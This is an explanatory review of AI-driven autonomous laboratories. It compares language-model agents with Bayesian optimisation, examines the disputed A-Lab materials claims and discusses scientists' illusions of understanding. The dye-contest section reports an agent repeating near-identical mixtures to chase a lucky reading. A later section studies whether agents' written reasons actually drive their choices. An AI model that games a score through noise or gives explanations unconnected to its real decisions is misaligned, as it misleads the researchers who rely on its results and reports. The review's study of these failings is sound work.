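The variance can also fall without the model becoming more accurate, for example when its length scale is too long. *Return on Experiment* therefore requires researchers to report whether the model's uncertainty is calibrated before anyone interprets such a score. It also gives them the option of measuring how much each experiment improves predictions of results the model has not seen. This tests learning more directly, but the laboratory has to pay for those extra results and should include them in *C*.

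## How do language-model agents perform when they run the campaign?

Language-model agents have found good results in several laboratory campaigns, and in one small comparison an agent needed fewer experiments than Bayesian optimisation. The evidence is still limited because few of these campaigns compared the agent with another method, and people sometimes changed the experiment while the agent was working on it.

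An agentic optimiser is a language model that chooses the next experiment itself. In each round it receives the results so far as text and reasons about them in writing. It may also write and run a short program before it proposes new settings. For example, after the first six runs of the invented yield campaign, an agent might fit a curve of yield against temperature, find a peak near 95 °C, and propose another run there with less catalyst.

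Bayesian optimisation applies the same kind of surrogate and the same acquisition function in every round. An agent can switch to a different surrogate in response to the results, use chemistry knowledge from its training, or skip the calculation. This makes it more flexible but harder to reproduce, because the same record of results can lead to different proposals.

### The dye-mixing contest

The most direct comparison is the food-colouring study of November 2026, in which Qin and colleagues gave both methods the same robot and three targets. Each method ran one campaign of 48 mixtures per target. The agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5. Its prompt labelled the inputs and outputs only as *x* and *y*, so the agent could not use knowledge of colour. It could run Python with standard statistical libraries, including one for Bayesian optimisation, but it had no web access and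 no data from the other campaigns.

A mixture counted as a match if its absorbance at all three wavelengths agreed with the target to within the instrument's stated accuracy, which is 0.01 units plus a small percentage of the reading. The final error in the table is the root mean square difference from the target, in the same units:

| Target | Runs to match: Bayesian optimisation | Runs to match: agent | Final error: Bayesian optimisation | Final error: agent |
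| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The agent matched every target first, although Bayesian optimisation finished closer to target 2. All the final errors except the error of 0.0292 are within the instrument's accuracy, so the differences between them mean little.

Each pairing ran only once, and if the two methods were equally good, the agent would win all three contests one time in eight. Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose to begin with equal parts of the four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. After these starting sets, Bayesian optimisation needed 9 and 22 more runs to match the first two targets, and the agent needed 5 and 18. Leaving out the starting runs therefore cuts the agent's lead from 11 runs to 4 on both targets. Much of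 its advantage on them may come from a shorter and better-planned start, which people could also give to Bayesian optimisation.

That doesn't explain target 3, where the agent first fitted a straight-line model, which failed because one of the absorbance readings levelled off. It then tried equations that level off, including two from biochemistry, and used one of them to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted error. The Gaussian processes had a general-purpose kernel and had to learn the shape from the data. The agent never used the Bayesian optimisation library.

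Speed and cost hardly mattered. The agent took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and Bayesian optimisation took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure each one. The language model cost about $21 for all three campaigns. Qin and colleagues say that further experiments may be needed for a more confident conclusion.

### Repeating mixtures for luck

The agent still had runs left after it matched each target. Once it had attributed the remaining error to noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures in search of a favourable reading. For target 3, it ran simulations to find the best sampling strategy for getting one. Any record set by such repeats would be a clear case of the optimizer's curse. The best readings in the three campaigns came in runs 20, 24 and 15, so the last 28, 24 and 33 runs brought no improvement.

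The agent's notes on target 2 may help explain why the two methods matched it with visibly different colours. After its first five mixtures, the agent concluded that *x*₁, which was the red dye, was unimportant, and it focused on the other dyes. The red dye probably did have little effect on the score, because the instrument measured only at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres, leaving a wide gap between the first two. But red dye affects how a mixture looks, so anyone who read the agent's note and knew what *x*₁ stood for had a reason to question the objective.

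### Other contests

Tests elsewhere give mixed results. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models on two benchmark problems, one of them a hydrogen-producing reaction with ten settings. Combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation worked better than Bayesian optimisation alone. Language models on their own did best when they chose one experiment at a time, as in the dye contest.

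*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) reports that language models were competitive with expected improvement on mathematical test functions, but that their performance was brittle and depended on the batch size, the number of settings and how far the researchers had transformed the function. The models were much stronger at choosing molecules, where they beat many specialised methods. In *SlowLab* (2026), a simulation of year-long greenhouse experiments, three low-cost language models stopped near a grower's standard settings and did clearly worse than a local optimiser that started with prior knowledge.

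Agents can also be compared with the people who would otherwise plan the experiments. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared an agent with a team of chemists in a physical search for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen. According to the summary in *La Agente Óptima*, the search had 25 settings and a budget of 160 experiments. The agent concentrated on a narrow group of recipes. The chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst with higher average activity than those from two separate agent runs. But they spent 34.7 person-hours deciding what to try, compared with about one hour of reasoning by the agent, so a laboratory short of staff might still prefer the agent.

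### An agent that supervises Bayesian optimisation

*La Agente Óptima* (September 2026) describes a system that leaves most choices of experiment to Bayesian optimisation. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent interprets it. A second agent, specialising in Bayesian optimisation, writes and tests a program for the campaign. This program runs the loop by itself and alerts the coordinating agent only when something needs interpreting. The language model can therefore revise the campaign without carrying out every routine step.

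In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the lamp had only five levels. The agent learned this from the equipment's description and restricted the search to those five. When the first experiment gave a yield of zero, the operator asked the agent to investigate. It retrieved the raw spectrum and found no peak where the product's signal should have been, evidence that the zero was real and not caused by a missed peak.

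In the agent's campaign, the best yield rose from 30% in the six starting experiments to 58.8% after 23 experiments. An earlier campaign on the same equipment, in which people directed the Bayesian optimisation, reached 70.9% in 50 experiments. That campaign had already reached 63.9% when its spending on consumables matched the agent's total. The agent's best yield was lower in both comparisons, but most of its experiments also aimed to save reagents and light.

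The agent's campaign cost 13% less in total and used 39% as much starting material. The language model cost about $110, more than the chemistry it directed. The savings came mainly from running fewer experiments, and a human-directed campaign can also save money by stopping early.

In the contact-angle campaign, the agent later recognised that recording failed measurements as 180° was a mistake. But nobody had told it that the backlight had shifted, so during the campaign it could not distinguish a camera fault from a bad mixture.

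### The protein-synthesis campaign

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks ran the largest campaign, on protein synthesis without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the goal was to make a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed whole plates of reactions, usually 78 recipes with four copies of each, and software rejected designs that the robots couldn't run. Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. The often-quoted total of 36,000 also includes reactions outside these rounds.

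Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left glucose and ribose as the only added ingredients, and the reactions made no protein.

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the benchmark of $698. Smith and colleagues calculated the benchmark from the cost and yield that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. They used that team's ingredient prices, which makes the costs easier to compare. But the two yields come from different laboratories, so part of the difference could be due to the equipment or the cell extract.

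It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The published figures imply that the cost per litre of reaction fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, while the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost, so more than half of the saving per litre must have come from using less of these two. But the standard workflow fixed the amounts of both. Every reaction was 25% cell extract, compared with 30% in the benchmark, and contained a little over half as much DNA as the benchmark. GPT-5's contribution was to find recipes that still gave a high yield with these smaller amounts.

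People helped raise the yield too. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell extract, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the benchmark recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but nobody tested the changes separately. OpenAI announced that the record took three rounds once GPT-5 had "the relevant paper and tools", but the better extract and DNA were introduced at the same time. No other optimiser worked on the same reactions, so an acceleration factor can't be calculated.

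The low cost is unlikely to come from one lucky measurement. Staff remade the best recipes by hand in small tubes, with four replicates of each, and the six that Smith and colleagues list cost between $422 and $470 per gram. It is less clear whether the recipes work for other proteins. When the team tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, only six of them yielded enough protein to see in a standard gel test.

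### An agent with limited authority

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) gave an agent a narrower job. Chemists prepared a plate of 28 small reactions intended to make an orange dye compound, with six oxidants at four amounts each, plus four controls. Claude Opus 5 chose the order in which an instrument measured the wells, interpreted the results and decided which measurements to repeat. A researcher had already approved the measuring method, the permitted wells and the maximum number of measurements, and separate software enforced these limits.

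During the campaign, the agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to start measuring before the researcher had switched on the agent's access, and three were for wells already in the queue. The checks prevented conflicts and wasted measurements but did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

The human researcher made the only change that bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the record.

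Potassium permanganate at the highest amount gave the most product. The best wells of the next three oxidants gave only about 7–8% as much. Each condition had a single well, but the estimated measurement uncertainty was only 13%, so measurement noise is very unlikely to explain the gap. Ordinary peak-integration software produced the same ranking, and chemists confirmed the product's identity with a pure sample.

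The agent had to measure every well in this campaign, so the results couldn't show how good its choices were. The researchers replayed the data in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits on the number of measurements. The agent usually reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. It found the best well in two of three campaigns limited to four measurements, and in every campaign that allowed eight or more. In the single campaign that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at measurement 21.

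Random order is a weak baseline here. Measuring the highest amount of each oxidant first would have found the best well in six measurements or fewer, although nobody could be sure beforehand that the highest amount would be best. The study did not test a rule like this or Bayesian optimisation.

### What written reasons add

An agent's written reasons can help people find faults that a list of settings and scores might not reveal. In the protein campaign, GPT-5's early notebook entries described the variation between replicates, which exceeded 40%, as a problem. Staff changed several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, including several that were central to the benchmark recipe, which it had not yet been given.

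An agent's reasons can also be tested by experiment. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (2026), an agent ranked possible mechanisms behind a molecule's behaviour and proposed a redesign based on the most likely one. The redesign was a falsifiable prediction, so an experiment could provide evidence against the mechanism. A standard Bayesian optimisation log contains a predicted number and its uncertainty, but no mechanism to test.

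An agent's explanation of its results may be plausible but wrong. GPT-5 noted that recipes with spermidine, a cheap ingredient, had higher protein yields. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with it and 0.131 without. But GPT-5 had chosen these recipes, so spermidine may have been more common in recipes that were better for other reasons. Three of the six best recipes, including the cheapest, contain none. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. In the catalysis contest, the agent made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work.

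A convincing argument is not good evidence that an experiment will succeed. In the first three rounds of the protein campaign, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored each design and its justification. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, which had no scoring.

### Do the reasons match the choices?

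An agent may cite earlier results to explain a choice even if those results had no effect on it. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested for this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, using existing data from gene experiments. An agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. In some runs it received the true results, and in others it received the same results randomly reassigned to different genes.

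With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the average number of successful choices, summed over five datasets, was about 265 with the true results and 270 with the shuffled ones. The agent's format included a reflection on the results before choosing, but the results evidently did not improve its choices. It probably relied on prior knowledge of the genes.

Gupta and colleagues tested older models without tools, and later evidence is mixed. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), a computational study, reports that an agent's proposals did respond to feedback and that its prior preferences varied with the task. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) detected no advantage in giving a language model repeated feedback over asking it for a single recommendation, but could not show that the two were equally good.

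The dye contest is better evidence that an agent can use laboratory results. The targets were random and the prompt hid the subject, so the agent could hardly have matched all three without learning from its measurements. Some of its written explanations could still be wrong. Its code is easier to check, because a reader can rerun a curve fit and see whether it leads to the mixture the agent chose. But the agent ran code only 12 times for the first target and 13 times for the second, so many of its choices rested on written reasoning or an earlier plan.

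*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) argues that when one agent does everything, its internal logic "remains untraceable". The paper's system divides the work between an agent that tries to explain abnormal results and two that look for patterns. This division shows which kind of reasoning led to a proposal, although an agent's account of its own reasoning could still be inaccurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a way to score such accounts by checking whether the explanations an agent favours fit the latest data, and whether the experiment it proposes tests the feature its reasoning identified.

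A laboratory could also run a version of the shuffling test on its own agent without any new experiments. In a copy of the yield campaign's record, the chemist could change the yield of run 6 from 67% to 20% and ask the agent for the next settings. Because an agent's answers vary, the chemist would need to repeat the request several times with both the original and the altered record. Yeow and colleagues ran 20 repeats at each of two stages of their campaign to measure this variation. If the agent's explanation cited run 6's good yield, but its proposals stayed close to run 6 when the recorded yield was 20%, the good yield would not be the real reason for them.

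## What happened when an autonomous laboratory reported dozens of new materials?

In November 2023, the team behind the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in Nature that the laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton University and University College London examined the evidence and concluded that none of them was new. In January 2026, the team withdrew its claim that the materials were new but maintained that the laboratory had made 36 of its targets. The dispute was about both what the laboratory had made and what counted as new.

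### Making compounds from a list

The A-Lab tried to make each compound on a list, so it had no single number to maximise. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the laboratory stopped working on a compound when that compound made up more than half of the product, or when it ran out of recipes.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The team looked for compounds predicted to be stable or nearly stable, with no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals. Software removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the remaining 432 candidates, 146 were also predicted to survive in air, and the team chose 58 with readily available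 ingredients.

For each target, one model found similar compounds in the literature and adapted their recipes, and another proposed a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. The laboratory tried up to five of these recipes, and if none worked, an algorithm used the results to propose others.

In their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues describe how the laboratory's algorithm found a better recipe for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, the same mixtures formed calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Turning these into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom, too little to drive the reaction well, so the algorithm tried other starting materials. One combination formed a different intermediate, which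 would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom in becoming the target. At 1,000 °C, this combination gave a powder that was 75% target.

Of the 41 materials the laboratory reported making, 35 came from the initial recipes, so the closed loop added only six.

A compound could still be possible to make after the laboratory ran out of recipes for it. For CaTiNiP₂O₉, the laboratory had 18 combinations of ingredients and four temperatures, or 72 possible experiments. It stopped once every combination appeared to lead to one of two sets of intermediates that would not react further. But the robots could not regrind a sample and heat it again, which is a standard way to help slow reactions. Researchers did this by hand, or used higher temperatures, for 11 of the failed targets and obtained two of them.

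Those two materials explain why the critics discuss 43 materials instead of 41. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, also give the success rate with human help as 78%. The original article gives 74% (43 of 58 targets), and reaches 78% only by leaving out three targets whose computed stability was doubtful.

### How software identified the powders

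A diffractometer directs X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they emerge at each angle. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart produce a peak where

*λ = 2d sin θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, and the instrument plots the peak at 2*θ*. Every crystal structure has its own pattern of peaks, and a mixture gives the sum of its components' patterns.

The A-Lab used a neural network to identify the components of each sample. For each target, the team trained the network on simulated patterns of known crystals containing the same elements, plus the target's own pattern, calculated from its predicted structure. To analyse a sample, the software made 100 copies of the network, switched off a random half of the connections in each, and took the most common answer, using the share of copies that gave that answer as the confidence. Because the network was trained on a fixed list of crystals, the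 copies could all give the same wrong answer if the right one wasn't on the list.

A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed set of crystals should produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each crystal to match the measurement. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

*R*_wp *= √[Σw(y*_measured *− y*_calculated*)² / Σw(y*_measured*)²]*

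where *y* is the intensity at each angle and *w* gives precise readings more weight. The team trained the program by rewarding it for reducing this number. The training data were eight patterns from a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and the test data were three mixtures of two other compounds.

The misfit can be a poor proxy for correct identification. Leeman and colleagues point out that a missing peak may raise the misfit no more than a slight error in the shape of a large peak. The shape error is usually harmless, but a missing peak can mean that the proposed crystal isn't in the sample.

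### Ordered and shuffled atoms

Many of the disputed compounds contain two metals that can occupy the same kind of position in the crystal. Each metal has its own positions in an ordered crystal, but real samples are often disordered, with the metals distributed at random among those positions. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because standard calculations can't put a fraction of an atom in one place.

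Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that people finished by hand, shows why this matters. Its atoms have the same basic arrangement as those in table salt, with magnesium and nickel sharing the metal positions. In the predicted structure, nickel occupies one particular position in every four. Layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium then alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium, and the pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). At the usual laboratory X-ray wavelength of 1.54 Å, this spacing should produce a peak at 21.1°. If the metals are shuffled, every layer has the same average composition, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel out and there is no peak there.

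The A-Lab diffraction pattern has no peak where the ordered compound should produce one. Leeman and colleagues also found that the metals were disordered in the structure file published with the article, although the article claimed the ordered compound.

The spacing of the atoms suggests what the powder was. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion to form a solid solution, a single crystal structure with both metals distributed through it. The width of the repeating unit is 4.2140 Å in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å in pure nickel oxide, and it changes almost in proportion to the composition. The published file gives 4.2031 Å, so nickel should account for about

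(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 26%

of the metal atoms, close to the 25% in the recipe. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the powder was an ordinary solid solution of the two oxides. The supplement to the corrected article cites a 1992 report of the same composition.

The team still counts this as a success because its rules, as already stated in the methods section of the 2023 article, accept a disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this rule because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. In their view, making the disordered compound doesn't confirm a prediction about the ordered one.

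### What the critics found

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab's own data classed 36 of the 43 materials as full successes and seven as partial, with the target making up less than half of the product. The headline figure of 41 therefore included seven that fell short of the laboratory's own threshold. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 full successes:

| Error | Materials affected | Example |
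| --- | --- | --- |
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the published fit left several peaks unexplained. The critics matched them with a mixture of two known barium compounds and leftover starting materials. One of those compounds, a disordered version of the target, made up 21% of the powder. So even if the disordered version counts as the target, it was far from being the main product.

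Other patterns could not settle the question. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering the metals changes only the heights of the peaks, and only slightly. X-rays scatter from electrons, so tin, with 50, and antimony, with 51, are hard to tell apart. One target containing both has almost the same calculated pattern as a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the predicted order is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

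These data don't rule out the predicted compounds. Leeman and colleagues argue that a known material is the better explanation when it fits the data equally well, so anyone claiming a new material has to show data that no known material fits.

The critics accepted that three of the 58 targets had probably been made as predicted: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. But other researchers had reported all three before the A-Lab article appeared, so the critics counted no discoveries. Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ was also one of the two that people finished by hand.

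CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound for which the closed loop had worked out a new route, was the only one of the 43 in which the critics found no significant problem. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its article. The team was not the first to report it, but correctly predicting the compound and finding a recipe for it are still good evidence for the system.

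The critics' analysis has limits too. They reconstructed the measurements from published images, didn't have the instrument settings and didn't carry out a full refinement for every compound. Their alternative explanations are strong for Mg₃NiO₄ but only preliminary for many of the phosphates.

### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to the first criticisms in December 2023 by posting more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Robert Palgrave, who led the critique with Leslie Schoop, described the automated refinement as "very beginner, completely novice human level".

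According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Ceder's new data supported the claim that the compounds contained the right ingredients. The data would help show that the lab had made the target compounds only if the measurements came from individual crystals. An average over a mixed powder can match the target's composition even when the elements are in several different compounds.

Nature published Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) on 19 January 2026. The team wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After analysing the patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. (These 36 are a different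 set from the critics' 36, which include the two compounds finished by hand.)

The corrected article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel". The success rate falls from 71% to 63%. As the critics had asked, the team now tests whether known compounds could explain each pattern, and reports that the 36 patterns fit satisfactorily only if the target is present. Many of the samples contain prominent by-products, so the corrected figure doesn't mean the laboratory made 36 pure materials.

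The team counts 36 successes and the critics count three. Much of the difference comes from disordered versions of the target materials, which the team accepts as successes and the critics treat as evidence against the predictions. They also disagree about some of the fits, and changing the definition of success wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### Was anything new to science?

The team's explanation of "new" covers only part of what it wrote in 2023. In the original article, the team described the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning absent from the data behind its recipes. But it also wrote that, as far as it knew, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. The correction removed this claim about the scientific literature.

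The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. Comparing that list with the results gives a very different picture from the overall success rate:

| Earlier report | Made or possibly made | Not made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found | 38 | 6 |
| None found | 4 | 9 |

The 42 compounds in the middle column include the two finished by hand and the four with inconclusive results. The laboratory did much better with compounds that chemists had already made, or nearly made, than with the rest. The sample is small, and the unreported compounds may be harder to make. Still, the 63% success rate for the whole list is a poor guide to how often the A-Lab would succeed with an unreported compound.

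Any claim that the laboratory made a material new to science now depends mainly on those four compounds, CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. They may not be the same four that the team classed as inconclusive. Leeman and colleagues considered the original fits for the last three too poor to count as evidence. The calculated pattern for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound, so the data couldn't show whether calcium had entered the crystal. Making purer samples and measuring which elements each crystal contains would be a better test than reanalysing the same patterns.

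The critics can therefore argue that the 2023 evidence did not establish any discoveries, even if the team's robots and recipe software made many compounds without access to the earlier reports, as the team can argue. Those reports even make the syntheses more believable, because they show that similar compounds can form.

### Software errors and human decisions

The automated analysis missed impurities and accepted poor fits. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not one of the critics, told Chemistry World that such systems need training to recognise when different atoms share a position. Until then, she said, a knowledgeable person has to determine what the laboratory made.

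The researchers made some of the most important mistakes. The software estimated how much of each target was in a powder, but the researchers decided to call the results novel materials. They treated a compound's absence from a few databases as evidence that it was new, although they acknowledged that their search was not exhaustive. When the automatic fit was poor, they analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes substituted a disordered structure. They then published the result as a success for the original target.

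Ceder's defence applies to the quality of the automated fits, since the experiment was meant to test what the laboratory could do alone. His defence doesn't justify the title or the claim about previous reports. A chemist could have compared Mg₃NiO₄ with known mixtures of magnesium and nickel oxide before publication without interfering with the robots' work.

Some checks would still have to happen during the campaign, because the A-Lab stops searching for a better recipe if its software wrongly identifies a powder as more than half target material.

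## Why do scientists misread automated progress, and what reduces the error?

Scientists can misread a campaign because a good recipe and a smooth model make them feel they understand the system, even when the data cover only a small region that people chose in advance. Experiments outside that region can improve the model, but it is less clear what corrects the beliefs of the people who use it.

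### Three illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists can make this error even when every measurement is correct, because the error is about their own knowledge. The article covers science as a whole and mentions self-driving laboratories only in passing, but each of the three illusions it describes has a counterpart in a closed-loop campaign.

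The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand something in more detail than they do. In the yield campaign, the chemist might feel sure that the catalyst breaks down above 100 °C, even though the results could be explained equally well by the product breaking down. Messeri and Crockett describe a similar mistake, the prediction–explanation fallacy, in which scientists treat a model built to predict results as if it explained them.

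In a single campaign, the illusion of exploratory breadth means mistaking the search space for everything anyone could test. Messeri and Crockett worry more about a whole research community drifting towards questions that suit its tools. If every laboratory's robots, like the A-Lab's, could not regrind powders, compounds that need regrinding might start to look impossible to make.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents every point of view. Messeri and Crockett argue that such tools carry the assumptions of their developers and training data. For example, a chemist writes the list of solvents that a Gaussian process searches and chooses the objective. The algorithm's selection of toluene is less impressive if the list contained only four solvents.

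### What the experiments tested

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments for the illusion of explanatory depth, but they only predict the other two illusions. In one experiment, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for doing so. In other studies, people overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, as did students after answering test questions with AI assistance.

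*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an article about language models as personal advisers, summarises two more experiments. Rozenblit and Keil found that people's confidence in their knowledge of everyday objects, such as zips, fell sharply when they had to explain how the objects work. Chromik and colleagues found that people who were given explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. A chemist looking at plots of a surrogate model may similarly overestimate how well they understand it.

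Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make these errors harder to catch. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more likely to trust AI when a task seemed objective, was difficult or needed careful thought, and when their workload was heavy. Another study found that people working outside their expertise trusted AI more. Laboratory research often meets these conditions, so scientists may well be prone to the bias, but this is an inference from studies in other settings.

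People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants overestimated the time and effort AI would save on simple tasks. Overall, AI assistance did not significantly reduce the time they took. Participants who had used AI for their first two tasks were more likely to choose it again, so experience did not correct the mistake. This is only weak evidence about how experts judge a campaign that lasts weeks.

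### Compared with a search by hand

Scientists can make all of these errors without a robot. A chemist working by hand may start from a familiar recipe, stay close to it, stop early (as most players did in the 50-chemist contest) and never publish the failures. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), six professional engineers tuned a simulated manufacturing process and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes. This makes each result easier to interpret but can miss improvements that require changing three settings together.

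Software can record every run of an automated campaign in order, including failures that a chemist might not write down, and outsiders can then use the record to check the conclusions. The A-Lab's critics could dispute its results because the team had published its diffraction patterns. But the automatic record starts after people have chosen the search space and the objective, so it may not mention a solvent that nobody thought to include.

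Automated campaigns should be compared with what the same scientists would have done by hand on the same budget, rather than with an ideal scientist who tries everything and reports every failure. Both searches should also be judged by the same test. The automated campaign may easily find the higher yield, but the chemist who changed one setting at a time might be better at predicting yields under new conditions, which is a better test of how well the scientists understand the reaction.

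Ten chemists working by hand will probably make different mistakes, and some may notice the others' errors, but ten laboratories with the same software, default kernel and instruments could all miss the same thing. Messeri and Crockett call this a scientific monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which is efficient but leaves a field more vulnerable to disease. The worry is reasonable, and complete records from each laboratory would not remove it.

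### Starting with people and finishing with an algorithm

Kanarik and colleagues tested whether people and algorithms should take turns. They simulated a plasma etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, a step in making chips. Players chose a recipe by changing 11 settings, such as pressure and gas flows, and had to meet targets for all the measured features of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the targets.

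The best engineer succeeded at a cost of $105,000. Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms then made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 recipes spread across the search space. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the engineer. The researchers stopped the attempts that reached $105,000, except one, which went on to cost $739,000.

Next, the algorithms received the engineer's first results and a narrower range that the engineer had chosen for each setting. The best algorithm then had a median total cost of $52,000, including the engineer's experiments. The timing of the handover mattered a lot. At the earliest of five handover points, each algorithm was still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. At the latest points, the engineer had already spent too much on fine-tuning.

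Much of the help came from the narrower ranges, which raised a random recipe's chance of success 90-fold, to 0.27%. They would also have excluded any good recipes outside them, so a human-guided start can both save money and narrow the search.

The comparison with the algorithms alone was somewhat unfair. After their starting set, the algorithms ran one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, at $1,250 each. The engineers also saw images of the hole, but the algorithms did not use them. The $105,000 result was the best of six single attempts, so it may partly reflect luck. The researchers found the best handover point by trying all five, which a real laboratory could not afford to do.

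Kanarik and colleagues also warn against trusting the algorithms too little. The algorithms changed many settings at once without explanation and sometimes tried recipes that looked like a step backwards. An engineer who intervened at that point could raise the cost.

People can also guide a search by judging its results. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, worked with microscope measurements of a lead titanate film. Each measurement produces a set of loop-shaped curves. The researchers wanted large, clean loops, but a score based only on area can favour noisy ones. In their method, a person looks at two measurements and picks the better one. A Bradley–Terry model converts many such choices into a score *u* for each measurement, so that

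*P(A preferred to B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))*

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Bayesian optimisation then searches the film for places with high scores.

In the team's earlier system, BOARS, people voted only near the start, until they were satisfied with the target, and the algorithm then continued alone. Biswas and colleagues now consider this a weakness, because something new may appear late in the search. In the 2026 version, software casts most of the votes by finding the most similar earlier measurement, and a person reviews them after every 15 or 30 votes. People corrected 16–25% of the votes on average. The share they corrected usually fell after the first reviews but sometimes jumped again, in some cases because the search had found better kinds of curve. This supports having people check votes throughout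 the search rather than hand over to the algorithm early on.

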